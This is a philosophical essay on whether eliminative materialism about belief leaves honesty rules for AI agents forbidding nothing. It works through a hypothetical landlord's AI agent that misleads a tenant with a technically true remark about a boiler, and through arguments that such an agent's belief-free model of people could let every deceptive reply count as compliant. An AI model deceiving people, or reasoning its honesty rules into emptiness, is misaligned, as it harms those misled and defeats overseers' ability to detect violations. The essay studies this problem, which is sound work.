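# Eliminative materialism about belief and what becomes of a ban on deception

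## What a ban on deception forbids and what the agent's model of people may lack

Eliminative materialism is the view that beliefs, desires and the other mental states of everyday explanation do not exist, and that a finished science of the brain will explain what humans do without mentioning them. Deception seems to require beliefs, since philosophers usually define it as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. If nobody has beliefs, it seems that nobody has ever deceived anybody and that a rule against deception forbids nothing.

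Denying that beliefs exist is mostly harmless among humans, because a convinced eliminativist still knows when he is tricking his neighbour. An artificial agent might be in a different position. Developers write honesty rules for AI systems in ordinary words, but a capable enough system might come to predict people from neural or computational variables, none of them labelled "belief". Whether the rule would still restrain that system depends partly on what beliefs are and partly on what a model of people must contain to work.

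### The boiler case and the definition of deceiving

A landlord uses an AI agent to answer questions from prospective tenants. One of them asks whether anyone has inspected the boiler. Nobody has, and the agent's records show this. The agent replies, "An engineer came last week." The reply is true, but the engineer came to read the meter. The tenant's credence (her degree of confidence, on a scale of 0 to 1) that someone has inspected the boiler rises from 0.4 to 0.9 after the reply, and she signs the lease.

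Most people would call this deception, and it fits the standard definition, which James Edwin Mahon gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). To deceive is to "intentionally cause to have a false belief" that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Deceiving requires success, so if the tenant had stayed at 0.4, the agent would only have tried to deceive her. A lie, by contrast, is still a lie if nobody believes it. The word "intentionally" excludes honest mistakes, as well as cases like a white wall that looks red under a red lamp. In one of Mahon's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers would say that Steffi deceived Paul, but many would say only that she misled him.

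The tenant comes to believe something false, but the sentence that leads her to believe it may be true. Mahon gives the case of Mary, whose boyfriend John asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call a true but misleading statement like this a palter. The traditional definition of lying requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so neither Mary nor the landlord's agent has lied, and a ban on lying alone would not forbid what they said.

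Deception also requires both the tenant and the agent to have beliefs. The tenant has to end up believing that someone inspected the boiler. The agent has to believe that nobody did and intend that she believe otherwise, so the content of its intention also includes the idea of her belief.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as deception. Suppose the tenant had arrived already sure that the boiler was fine, and the agent's remark merely stopped her from asking for the certificate. Mahon and several others count this as deceiving, because without the remark she would have given up a false belief, or at least been more likely to. Preventing a true belief is more contentious. Suppose the agent removes from her file the one page that shows the missing inspection, and she never forms any view about the boiler. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan call this negative deception. Mahon is unpersuaded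 because ignorance differs from error, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking it is Riga.

Mahon's entry lists seven definitions of deception, which differ on almost every point, but all seven refer to the deceived person's beliefs. Three count the loss or prevention of a true belief. Two of those three also accept "allowing" in place of "causing", and one does not require intention. The entry also quotes a definition of lying, from D. L. Smith, that does not mention belief: behaviour whose function is to give others false information or to deprive them of true information. That definition is an outlier, and it relies on "function" and "information", which themselves need explaining.

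### How AI companies word the rule

*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants the Claude models it trains to behave, asks Claude to be helpful "while avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive", and leaves "deceptive" to its ordinary meaning. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports that a company publishes about a new model), gives more detail. It defines non-deception as "not creating false impressions through framing, omission, or technically-true-but-misleading statements", and truthfulness as asserting only what one believes to be true. These definitions refer to the hearer's impressions and the speaker's beliefs. The clause on technically true statements clearly covers the reply about the engineer.

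OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) paraphrases as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This description emphasises the model's own statements and doesn't mention the hearer's state of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example from the new version that fits this emphasis. A user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for the bereaved. The model may not invent a death in the family, and has to tell the user that it failed and ask whether they will pay.

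An invented death is a false statement, so a rule about statements is enough to forbid it. The boiler case is harder because the agent made no false statement but kept quiet about the fact that it knew nobody had inspected the boiler. One could read the paraphrase either way on whether the agent was truthful about what it knew.

Replacing "belief" with "impression" doesn't remove the difficulty either. Someone who has the impression that the boiler was inspected takes the world to be a certain way, which is most of what people mean by "belief". OpenAI emphasizes the speaker, but this introduces the word "knows", which also describes a state of mind.

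A second feature of these rules is how firmly they bind. The clearest kind of ban is a constraint on action rather than a goal to be weighed against others. An agent under a constraint picks the best available action that deceives no one, however much it could gain by deceiving. An agent with honesty as a goal subtracts a penalty for each false belief in the world, so it will mislead the tenant whenever the rent is worth more than the penalty. It might even mislead one tenant to stop someone else from misleading five.

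Neither company treats honesty quite as an absolute constraint. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. It lists truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override. That post predates the October revision, but the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. Anthropic places honesty under being "broadly ethical", a priority that Claude is to weigh with others in an overall judgement, and keeps a separate list of hard constraints, such as not helping with bioweapons.

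The strict constraint still shows most plainly what goes wrong. If *D* is empty, the constraint removes nothing from *A*, so the agent may take any action in *A*. The penalty vanishes too, since the count of false beliefs is then zero whatever the agent does. The failure would also be hard to spot, because an agent that never deceives anyone and an agent for which "deceive" picks out nothing would both log zero violations. Anthropic says one advantage of clear rules is that they "make violations easier to identify", which is true provided that the words in the rule still sort actions into the forbidden and the allowed.

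### A model of people with no entry for belief

Folk psychology is the everyday way of explaining people by what they believe, want and intend. For example, "She signed because she thought someone had inspected the boiler and she wanted a warm flat" explains what the tenant did and supports a guess about what she would have done had the agent told her about the meter. Believing that someone inspected the boiler and wanting the flat to be warm are propositional attitudes, mental states directed at a proposition, which is what a "that" clause expresses. Intending is another. An eliminativist rejects all propositional attitudes, including the agent's intention to deceive as well as the tenant's false belief.

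Those who write rules for AI systems rely on folk psychology both to describe the system and to anticipate how it will reason. Anthropic openly describes Claude in terms normally reserved for humans, such as "virtue" and "wisdom", and explains that it expects Claude's reasoning to "draw on human concepts by default" because so much human text goes into the training. That expectation is reasonable for a system that learned about people mainly by reading what they wrote. It could fail for a system that learned about people by some other route, or for one that started from human concepts and later found something that predicts better.

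Suppose the landlord's agent is of that kind. Its model of people, the part that predicts what humans will do, takes in the sounds that reach the tenant and the state of her nervous system, and predicts her neural activity and whether she signs. The agent runs several possible replies through the model and says the one with the best forecast. The conversation can then be described in two ways.

| Moment | In folk psychology | In the agent's model |
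|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | She doubts that anyone has inspected the boiler (credence 0.4) | A pattern of neural activity; signing is unlikely |
| The reply | She takes the engineer's visit to have been an inspection | Sound arrives and the activity changes |
| After the reply | She is confident, and wrong (credence 0.9) | A different pattern; signing is likely |
| The lease | She signs because of what she believes | Her hand moves as forecast |

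The right-hand column has no variable named "believes" or "wrong". The agent has a record that nobody inspected the boiler, but it has no entry that compares the tenant's state with that record and marks a mismatch. So when it searches its options for actions that cause a false belief, it may genuinely find none.

The agent's model of people may lack more than belief. Mahon's own definition of deceiving also requires the deceiver to work by bringing about evidence. Andrew does not deceive Ben if he makes him believe in English vampires by drugging him or operating on his brain, but he does if he writes a book that purports to prove they exist and Ben comes to believe in them by reading it. The distinction seems right, and it would matter a good deal to anyone policing an agent that could do either. But in a purely neural model of the tenant, a sentence and an electric current are both inputs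 that change her brain, so a model without belief may well lack the distinction between giving a person evidence and simply altering her.

The referent of a word is what the word picks out in the world. An ontology shift is a change in the basic kinds of thing that an agent's model of the world contains. For example, a delivery robot might be told to stay off private roads. Its first map lists roads and their owners, so obeying is easy. Then it gets a far more accurate map that records only heights and surface materials on a fine grid. The private roads still exist, so the phrase "private road" has kept its referent. The robot can probably recover the roads by finding long flat strips of asphalt, but it will have a harder time recovering who owns them, because height and surface material don't indicate ownership.

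Belief might be like the roads, or like the ownership. Eliminativists think it is like neither, because on their view the old map showed something that was never on the ground. Their conclusion about the ban then takes only a few steps:

1. To deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief.
2. Nobody has beliefs, false or otherwise.
3. So no action deceives anybody.
4. A ban on deception forbids only actions that deceive somebody.
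5. So the ban forbids nothing.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject the premise that there are no beliefs, find a better definition of deceiving, or hold that the people who wrote the ban meant more by it than the definition captures. In any case, the tenant has signed for a flat with an uninspected boiler and would not have done so had the agent mentioned the meter.

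The agent's problem doesn't depend on the second step. Even if beliefs are real, an agent whose model doesn't include them could fail to see that its reply causes a false one. The change in the tenant's credence from 0.4 to 0.9 therefore raises two questions. The first is whether there is still a fact about her that the ban concerns. The second is whether, if there is, an agent that represents her only as neural activity and her likelihood of signing can find it.

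## The eliminativist view that there are no beliefs

Eliminativists hold that people have no beliefs and therefore no degrees of belief, so the tenant has none that could rise from 0.4 to 0.9. Something in her brain changes when the agent mentions the engineer, and she signs as a result. But on this view, calling that change a belief is a mistake of the same kind as calling a seizure a demon.

### Folk psychology as a failing theory

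Paul Churchland made the best-known case for this view in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981). He starts by claiming that folk psychology is an empirical theory whose laws could be wrong. One law is that anyone who fears that something is so wants it not to be so. Another is that someone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, will believe *q* unless she is confused or distracted. So a tenant who believes that an engineer inspected her boiler, and that an inspected boiler is safe, will believe that hers is safe.

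Churchland compares the laws of folk psychology with those of physics. The phrase "has a mass of *n*" needs a number to complete it, and "believes that *p*" needs a proposition. Physical laws use relations between numbers, while folk psychology uses relations between propositions, such as one following from another. He also holds that a theoretical word gets its meaning from the laws in which it appears, so if the laws about belief are badly wrong, the word "belief" may not refer to anything. Looking inward doesn't settle whether beliefs exist, because a person who is certain that she has them is applying the same theory to herself, and she could be wrong, as people were when they were certain that they could see the sphere of the heavens turning.

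If folk psychology is a theory, we can judge how good it is, and Churchland thinks it is poor. It explains almost nothing about why people sleep, what mental illness is, how memory finds the right item so quickly or how anyone catches a ball on the run. It has particular trouble with learning, which it treats as acquiring and storing propositional attitudes. An infant first has to learn how to form and store those attitudes, and it can't learn that by storing more of them.

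The theory also has a bad history. People once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy, but over the past two or three thousand years they have come to explain only humans and the higher animals this way. Even there, Churchland says, we are hardly better at explaining behaviour than Sophocles was. He thinks folk psychology's worst failing is its poor fit with other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience increasingly form a single account of what humans are and do, and "believes that *p*" has no visible place in it.

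Churchland concludes only that folk psychology is "a serious candidate for outright elimination," and he adds that nobody can yet insist on anything stronger. The argument against the ban depends on the stronger premise that nobody has beliefs, which he does not claim to have shown.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives the usual replies. A theory can be incomplete without being false, and folk psychology has prompted productive research in scientific psychology. It also predicts people's behavior well, which would be surprising if it were radically wrong. Churchland suspects that much of this success comes from applying the theory selectively and forcing the interpretation. Still, his list of failures seems the weakest part of the case, because it shows that folk psychology leaves things out, not that it is wrong about what it covers. A ban on deception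 only needs folk psychology to be right that people act on how they take the world to be. The poor fit with neuroscience is more worrying because it casts doubt on that claim too.

Functionalists try to explain the poor fit by defining a belief as whatever state plays a certain causal role. On this view, one shouldn't expect to find beliefs by looking at neurons, any more than one finds a program by looking at transistors. Churchland answers that an alchemist could have said the same. Alchemists explained the shine of metals by a spirit called mercury. Once chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have redefined "ensouled by mercury" as a functional state, such as being disposed to reflect light, to liquefy when heated and so on. Since this defence would rescue almost any theory, it can't show that folk psychology is a good one. Churchland allows that the right account of the mind may be functional,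 but he expects it to resemble folk psychology about as much as modern chemistry resembles alchemy.

### Stich on sorting mental states by content

Folk psychology sorts beliefs by their content, meaning what they are about. The tenant and her brother share a belief if both believe that someone inspected the boiler, however much their minds differ otherwise. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stephen Stich argued that a scientific psychology shouldn't sort mental states this way. His reasons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them, were that sorting by content ignores differences that affect what a state causes, is very vague, and fails for small children and people with mental illness.

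Suppose the tenant's three-year-old repeats that the boiler is safe but has no idea what a boiler does or what could go wrong with one. There may be no good answer to whether the child believes it. Stich proposed sorting mental states by their syntax rather than by their content, where syntax means the formal or physical properties that determine what the states cause.

Stich acknowledged that this wouldn't show that beliefs don't exist, since chairs and clothes exist though no science uses those categories. Years later, replying to the philosopher Frances Egan, he agreed that his position on content had become "less than clear".

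### A network with no separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, tried to show how the stronger conclusion could follow. They begin with folk psychology's assumption that each belief is a separate state, has a content, and can cause things while other beliefs stay idle. They call this propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

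Their other example is Inspector Clouseau, who hears the butler say he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. Folk psychology assumes there is a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

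The authors then built a small neural network for which such questions seem to have no answer. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and each unit after the input layer has a bias, a number added to what it receives. This network, called Network A, had 16 input units, 4 hidden units in the middle and 1 output unit. It had to judge 16 sentences, 10 true and 6 false, each coded as a string of 16 digits. The table gives three of them, along with a sentence that only a second network had to learn.

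| Sentence | Code for the animal | Code for the feature | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | 1 (true) |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | 0 (false) |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | 1 (true) |

A standard learning procedure, backpropagation, adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalized a little. It correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although neither was among the 16 training sentences.

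Network A has, in some sense, stored the information that dogs have fur, but no part of the network stands for "Dogs have fur" alone. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and 5 biases. Many of them contribute to each answer, and each one helps to store information about many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether one piece of information, rather than another, was at work on a given occasion. In folk psychology, we expect to be able to answer that question about Clouseau.

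Network B learned the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a more traditional model of memory, adding that sentence would be like adding a card to a filing cabinet, and the new card would be the difference between the two systems. Networks A and B differ in many places at once, and none of those differences is the new belief. They also share no feature, describable in terms of units and weights, that makes both of them store the information that dogs have fur. Folk psychology treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that matters to psychology. If memory works as these networks do, those people are not alike in that way.

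The paper concludes that there are no beliefs if human memory works like these networks. It doesn't argue that human memory works this way, and it calls the models "tiny toys". It also discusses several ways of finding beliefs in the network. One is to identify the belief with the pattern across the four hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" is 21, 75, 73, 12. But that pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Another is to identify the belief with the network's standing disposition to produce the pattern. That disposition lasts, but the paper replies that the same weights underlie all such dispositions, so none can be active while the others are idle.

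They had less to say against the suggestion that the network stores sentences separately in a way nobody has noticed yet. They conceded that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument, and left it to critics to show that such a discovery was likely.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, read the argument as assuming that activating the units and connections that encode one representation must also activate every other representation they encode. They offered a concrete network as a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the general lesson from their reply that sufficiently sophisticated analysis may pick out the causally relevant pieces of information even when the storage looks hopelessly mixed. A defender of the original argument can object that the separable features of their network aren't the ones spread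 across it. Even so, failing to see a belief in a list of weights is weak evidence that none is there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism raises a further problem. Networks A and B are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass only from input to output, and such networks are too weak to explain even short-term memory.

The boiler case points to another weakness. The tenant hears five words and acquires one new piece of misinformation, and as far as anyone can tell, her views on fish don't change. Ramsey and colleagues mention a similar objection, that one can simply tell Henry where the keys are, while teaching one of their networks a new sentence takes massive retraining. They answer that this bears only on whether human memory works like their networks, which they never claimed. That is a fair defence of their conditional claim, but anyone who uses it against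 the ban has to show that human memory does work that way, and these networks are bad at handling cases where a single remark misleads someone.

### Demons and weeds

When people stopped explaining strange behaviour by demons, they concluded that demons had never existed. Nothing in the modern account of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome is close enough to a malevolent spirit for the word to refer to it. Weeds, by contrast, do exist, even though botanists have no use for the word. What counts as a weed depends on what the gardener wants, so the category cuts across natural kinds of plant.

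The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these examples to separate two claims that are both called eliminativism. The first is that the word "belief" refers to nothing. The second is that beliefs exist, but the category is useless to science. The encyclopedia argues that the second claim isn't strictly eliminativism, and Stich's argument from content supports only the second claim.

The network argument seems to include both the claim that there are no separate states for separate beliefs and the claim that people who believe that dogs have fur would form a jumble. The intended conclusion is that beliefs are like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, and it depends on the first claim. The second claim supports a much weaker conclusion, since weeds are a jumble too, and they exist. Egan makes a similar point in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*: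 quantum physics doesn't vindicate our everyday talk of tables and chairs, but nobody should infer that there are no tables.

Discovering that a word doesn't name a scientific category affects a rule differently from discovering that the word refers to nothing. Suppose a council fines people who let weeds grow over the pavement. The fines still stand if a botanist testifies that "weed" isn't a scientific category. But if the council also fines people for keeping demons, nobody can break that rule, because there are no demons. A ban on deception can therefore still apply even if psychologists have dropped the word "belief", as long as the tenant has something that the word picks out. The ban becomes impossible to break only if she has nothing of the kind.

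### How every action comes to comply

If there are no beliefs, no action would deceive anyone, so a ban on deception lets the agent take any action open to it.

In the boiler case, the agent could say that nobody has inspected the boiler, that an engineer came last week, or that a certified inspector approved the boiler on Monday. All three replies comply with the ban on deception. The third is made up, but a ban on lying wouldn't prohibit it either, because an agent without beliefs can't believe that what it says is false.

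Other honesty rules would forbid too much if there were no beliefs. Anthropic's constitution for Claude defines being truthful as sincerely asserting only what one believes to be true. A speaker without beliefs can never meet that condition, so the rule would forbid every sincere assertion, even true and helpful ones. An agent that took both rules literally could mislead the tenant in any way that did not involve a sincere assertion.

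An eliminativist needn't welcome any of this. Churchland says that eliminative materialism doesn't end "our normative concerns", and that people will have to rebuild them in the terms of a mature neuroscience. He would presumably want a better rule about what one may do to the tenant, and eliminativists could try to supply one in several ways, but the agent is working under the old rule.

The agent's confidence in eliminativism also matters. Suppose an agent treats honesty as a goal and subtracts 10 points for each false belief it causes, while the lease is worth 6 points. If its credence in eliminativism is 0.2, it expects to lose 0.8 × 10 = 8 points by misleading the tenant, so it tells her the truth. It will mislead her only if that credence rises above 0.4. An agent that shared Churchland's stated view, that elimination is a serious possibility, might therefore behave quite well. The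 danger comes from an agent that has become convinced of eliminativism, or from one whose model of people never included beliefs.

### Whether eliminativism refutes itself

Many philosophers have suspected that we can dismiss eliminativism without waiting for neuroscience. Lynne Rudder Baker and Paul Boghossian, among others, argue that it refutes itself. In the simplest version of the argument, an eliminativist asserts that there are no beliefs. Asserting something requires believing it, so the eliminativist has at least one belief, and eliminativism is false. If this argument worked, eliminativism would not threaten the ban on deception, whatever the brain turned out to contain.

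The usual reply is that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. The claim that asserting requires believing is part of folk psychology, and eliminativists think that people assert things without having beliefs. Churchland illustrates the mistake with an analogy that he credits to Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, people thought that living things differed from dead ones by having a substance called vital spirit. If someone had denied that it existed, his opponents would have replied that, by his own account, he had no vital spirit, so he was dead and his words were meaningless noise. Their objection assumes that life requires vital spirit, which he was denying.

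Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism About Content*, gives the name "transcendentalism" to the view that eliminativism about content must be false, not just that it is in fact false. He argues that every argument for this view begs the question in the same way. This seems right about the simple version. The vital-spirit case shows that a doctrine can sound absurd merely because everyone describes it in the terms it rejects, though it doesn't show that eliminativism is true or even likely.

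### From "belief" to "false"

Boghossian has a subtler argument, that the reasons people give for doubting mental content apply just as well to sentences. If nothing about the tenant's brain makes one of its states about the boiler rather than the meter, it's hard to see what makes the word "boiler" about boilers. Wright (1993), in *Eliminative Materialism*, traces doubts about content to Quine, Kripke and Putnam, among others. He also describes a milder position, on which people keep talking about content but such talk no longer states facts.

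Boghossian thinks doubt about all content is incoherent. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Content and Justification* gives a crude version of his reasoning. A sentence's truth-condition is what would have to be so for the sentence to be true. Someone who thinks all talk of truth-conditions is mistaken seems committed to saying that every sentence of the form "*S* has truth-condition *p*" is false. But a sentence can be false only if it has a truth-condition that is not met. So those sentences have truth-conditions, and a sentence that correctly attributes one to them would be true.

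Devitt and Georges Rey reply that this, too, begs the question, because an eliminativist can refuse to explain meaning in terms of truth-conditions. She would then need some other account of what sentences do. In their view, having so much left to explain makes eliminativism implausible but not incoherent. Barrio, in *Trascendentalismo, contenido semántico y verdad*, argues that one can consistently call sentences true while denying that they, or thoughts, have contents.

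Whoever is right about coherence, extending eliminativism from thoughts to sentences undermines an obvious repair to the ban. The repair is to forbid the agent to say anything false, without mentioning the tenant's beliefs. This rule would allow the reply about the engineer, which is true, but forbid the claim about the invented inspector. If sentences have no content, the rule allows that claim too, because nothing the agent says is false.

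Not every argument for eliminativism extends beyond belief in this way. The network argument depends on whether human memory stores its contents separately, and a printed lease consists of separate sentences however its reader's memory works. Someone persuaded only by that argument could give up the word "belief" and keep "false", unless she also thinks that sentences get their meaning from their users' beliefs. Doubts about content itself also apply to written records, such as the agent's own entry that nobody has inspected the boiler. If that entry has no content, it can't contradict anything the agent tells the tenant.

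## Rules an eliminativist could still give an agent

An eliminativist who objects to what the agent did to the tenant can fix the rule in two ways. She can keep the word "belief" without holding that beliefs exist, or she can rewrite the rule in terms of something she thinks brains do contain.

### Keeping belief as a fiction

Joyce points out in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide* that "eliminating" beliefs can mean denying that they exist or dropping the word. People usually do both, as they did with vital spirit, but they needn't. Mental fictionalism is the view that beliefs don't exist, or may not, but that talk of them is a story worth keeping because it is useful. Some fictionalists claim that people already treat talk of beliefs as a story. Others, whom Joyce calls revolutionary, admit that people mean it literally but recommend that they treat it as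 a story instead. Revolutionary fictionalism suits someone drafting a rule, because the drafter can stipulate what its words mean.

Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, shows how to do this by adding a prefix to sentences about the mind. "Santa Claus wears a red suit" is odd if taken literally, since Santa doesn't exist, but "According to common folklore, Santa Claus wears a red suit" is true. Similarly, an eliminativist can't accept that beliefs cause actions, but she can accept that, according to folk psychology, beliefs cause actions. To make this precise, Parent supposes that someone has written folk psychology down as a list of sentences, *F*, from which a computer can derive consequences. On the new reading, a sentence about the mind is true just when it follows from *F*.

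Folk psychology doesn't mention the tenant, of course. Joyce replies that Einstein's theory doesn't mention the star 66 Tauri either, yet together with facts about the star it has consequences for the star's light. So *F* supplies general principles and the agent supplies the facts. In the boiler case, the agent could reason like this:

1. According to *F*, someone who asks whether a thing has happened, and hears about a visit that would normally involve it, comes to believe that it happened, other things being equal.
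2. The tenant has asked about an inspection, and would hear "An engineer came last week."
3. So according to *F*, she would come to believe that someone inspected the boiler.
4. The agent's records show that nobody did.
5. So according to *F*, the reply would cause a false belief.

A ban on whatever counts as deceiving according to *F* therefore forbids the reply, even if there are no beliefs. Deceiving also requires an intention, so *F* must also include principles about the agent. One might be that anyone who chooses a reply to get a lease signed also intends to produce the belief that leads to the signature.

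### Why Parent recommends fictionalism to eliminativists

Parent's own argument, which isn't about rules, starts from a problem Boghossian raised for eliminativists who defend themselves with a thin notion of truth. On this notion, calling "snow is white" true is just saying that snow is white, so an eliminativist can call sentences true or false without granting that they represent anything. But then every true sentence is true in the same thin way, and she can't say that neuroscience describes reality while everyday psychology doesn't.

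Parent thinks the prefix gives the eliminativist the contrast she wants. GABA is a chemical that neurons use for signalling, and the sentence "GABA is present at the synapse" is true if GABA is present at the synapse. "Beliefs cause actions", when she uses it as a convenient story, is true if it follows from *F*. To get this contrast, she has to give up the claim that any sentence, even one in neuroscience, is true in more than the thin sense. Parent himself is agnostic about whether folk psychology is only a fiction.

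A thin notion of truth is enough for the ban on deception. An agent can take the words that follow "she believes that" and check whether its records contain their negation, even if those records have no content, because a computer can do this by comparing strings.

### The threat of fictionalist suicide

Revolutionary fictionalists ask people to make believe that others have beliefs. But make-believe is also one of the mental states that folk psychology describes, so fictionalists seem to recommend something that nobody can do on their own view. Joyce calls this fictionalist suicide. He considers it harder to answer than the charge that eliminativism refutes itself, because eliminativists can say that there are no beliefs without saying that anybody believes this, whereas fictionalists explicitly recommend make-believe.

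Joyce partly defends fictionalism. Suppose a person's brain is in a distinctive state, B, whenever she believes something according to folk psychology, and in another state, M, whenever she is making believe according to folk psychology. The fictionalist can then recommend state M towards the claim "the tenant believes that someone inspected the boiler", using "make-believe" as shorthand for M. An anthropologist might likewise call an object *tapu* without believing in tapu, because it is quicker than describing how the tribe classifies things. Joyce concedes that fictionalism, taken literally, still fails, though something in its spirit survives.

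A rule for a machine avoids most of this trouble, since deriving sentences from a list requires no pretending. But one could still ask why state B isn't simply belief. Joyce answers by analogy that the women accused of witchcraft may all have had something in common, such as threatening the men in charge, but that didn't make them witches.

The example also shows how a rule that relies on a fiction could go wrong. If the council rewords its ban to fine anyone who, according to demonology, keeps a demon, people can break the ban, and the fines will probably fall on families with a sick relative. Making a rule breakable doesn't make it a good rule. The fictional ban on deception is worth having only if *F* tracks something about the tenant that matters, and an eliminativist who relies on the ban must explain what that is.

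### Whether the fiction binds an agent that doesn't need it

Joyce treats revolutionary fictionalism as advice, which may be good for one group and bad for another. He imagines a man called Paul who can manage without talking about beliefs but whose neighbours can't. Paul is like an atheist in a devout community. Fictionalism may be reasonable for the neighbours but not for Paul. The landlord's agent is in Paul's position because it predicts signatures from neural activity and doesn't need the fiction that people have beliefs.

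Parent's version makes this problem worse because it applies the fictional reading only where folk psychology is practically indispensable. For example, a family at a restaurant can predict that Dad will want margarine because he thinks it's healthier, but they can't track millions of neurons firing. Elsewhere, words like "belief" keep their literal meaning, so the eliminativist can still say that there are no beliefs. An agent that can track the neurons may never need folk psychology. If "indispensable" means indispensable to the agent, the ban on deception must then be read literally, and it forbids nothing if there are no beliefs.

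The drafter can fix this by applying the fictional reading to the ban wherever the agent deals with people. The ban then binds the agent even if it has no need for the fiction, because a constraint, unlike advice, doesn't have to be useful to those it binds. Some court rules treat a document sent by post as served on a fixed day, even if everyone knows it arrived later. A litigant who has no use for that fiction must still meet the deadline.

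The fiction is harder to maintain when the agent doesn't need it. A failed neural forecast gives the agent a reason to correct its neural model, but not *F*, and *F* will have gaps. In Parent's example, folk psychology may not settle whether Miley, a smoker, wants to quit but can't, or could quit but doesn't really want to. He lets the fictionalist fill such gaps however she likes, which is harmless when *F* only helps her say what she thinks exists. In a ban, *F* determines which acts are forbidden, so the agent can't be allowed to edit it. Even if the developers keep *F* fixed, an agent that searches for the reply most likely to produce a signature may find one that misleads the tenant in a way that no principle in *F* covers.

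Parent also considers the objection that fictionalism depends on a future science of the mind and will have nothing to add once that science arrives. He replies that fictionalism will still help eliminativists say what exists. The objection has less force when applied to the ban, since the agent couldn't work out what it may do to the tenant from a complete neural theory of her alone.

### Churchland's maps

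The other repair draws on Paul Churchland's later work, especially *Plato's Camera* (2012). Isaac (2014) explains the basic idea in *Review of Paul M. Churchland, Plato's Camera*. A network with four hidden units, like the one that learned that dogs have fur, responds to each input with four numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional activation space. A network with *n* hidden units has an *n*-dimensional space. Training arranges the points into groups. In one of Churchland's favourite examples, a network learned only to reproduce pictures of faces, yet male and female faces ended up in separate regions, and pictures of the same person lay close together.

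Churchland thinks that brains learn in a similar way and that the results work like maps. According to 斎藤's *Paul M. Churchland, Plato's Camera*, distances between points on the map mirror similarities between things in the world. Sensory input at a given moment picks out a place on the map, as a "you are here" arrow does. No part of the map is a proposition, so the map isn't true or false, but it can fit its domain well or badly.

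These ideas apply to the agent as well as the tenant. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026), by a former doctoral student of his, argues that Churchland first developed them for artificial networks, so they suit today's language models whether or not brains work that way. An eliminativist could then describe the boiler case without mentioning the agent's or the tenant's beliefs. The agent's map places the engineer's visit among meter readings, and the agent picks a reply that leads the tenant to place it among inspections.

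A successor rule is meant to serve the same purpose as the deception ban without using the word "belief". The obvious one is "do not worsen the fit of a person's map."

The rule assumes that brains contain such maps. *Neural Representations Unobserved* argues that nobody has observed map-like representations in neuronal activity at any scale. If no such maps exist, the successor rule is as empty as the ban it replaces.

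### What measures the fit

Churchland compares two maps by laying one over the other and turning it until the points line up. Isaac thinks a matching shape isn't enough, because France is roughly a hexagon but most hexagons aren't maps of France. Two people's brains will also usually use different numbers of neurons for the same job, which gives their maps different numbers of dimensions.

Neuroscientists can avoid the problem of dimensions by comparing the dissimilarities between neural responses rather than the responses themselves, a method Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) describe in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*. Ten stimuli give 45 distances however many neurons respond, so researchers can compare individuals, species and computer models. They use the method to study how brains and models represent things, but a drafter could adapt it to score how well a person's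 map fits the world. For each pair of things, the drafter would subtract their actual difference from their distance on the map and square the result. The score would be the sum of these squares, with zero meaning a perfect fit. The hexagon problem would remain, because someone would still have to say which point stands for which thing.

Here is how the score might look for three kinds of visit to a flat, with invented numbers.

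| Pair of visits | Real difference | Tenant's map at first | After "An engineer came last week" | After a lesson that meter readers check boilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and repair | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inspection and meter reading | 8 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Repair and meter reading | 8 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Total misfit | | 3 | 3 | 53 |

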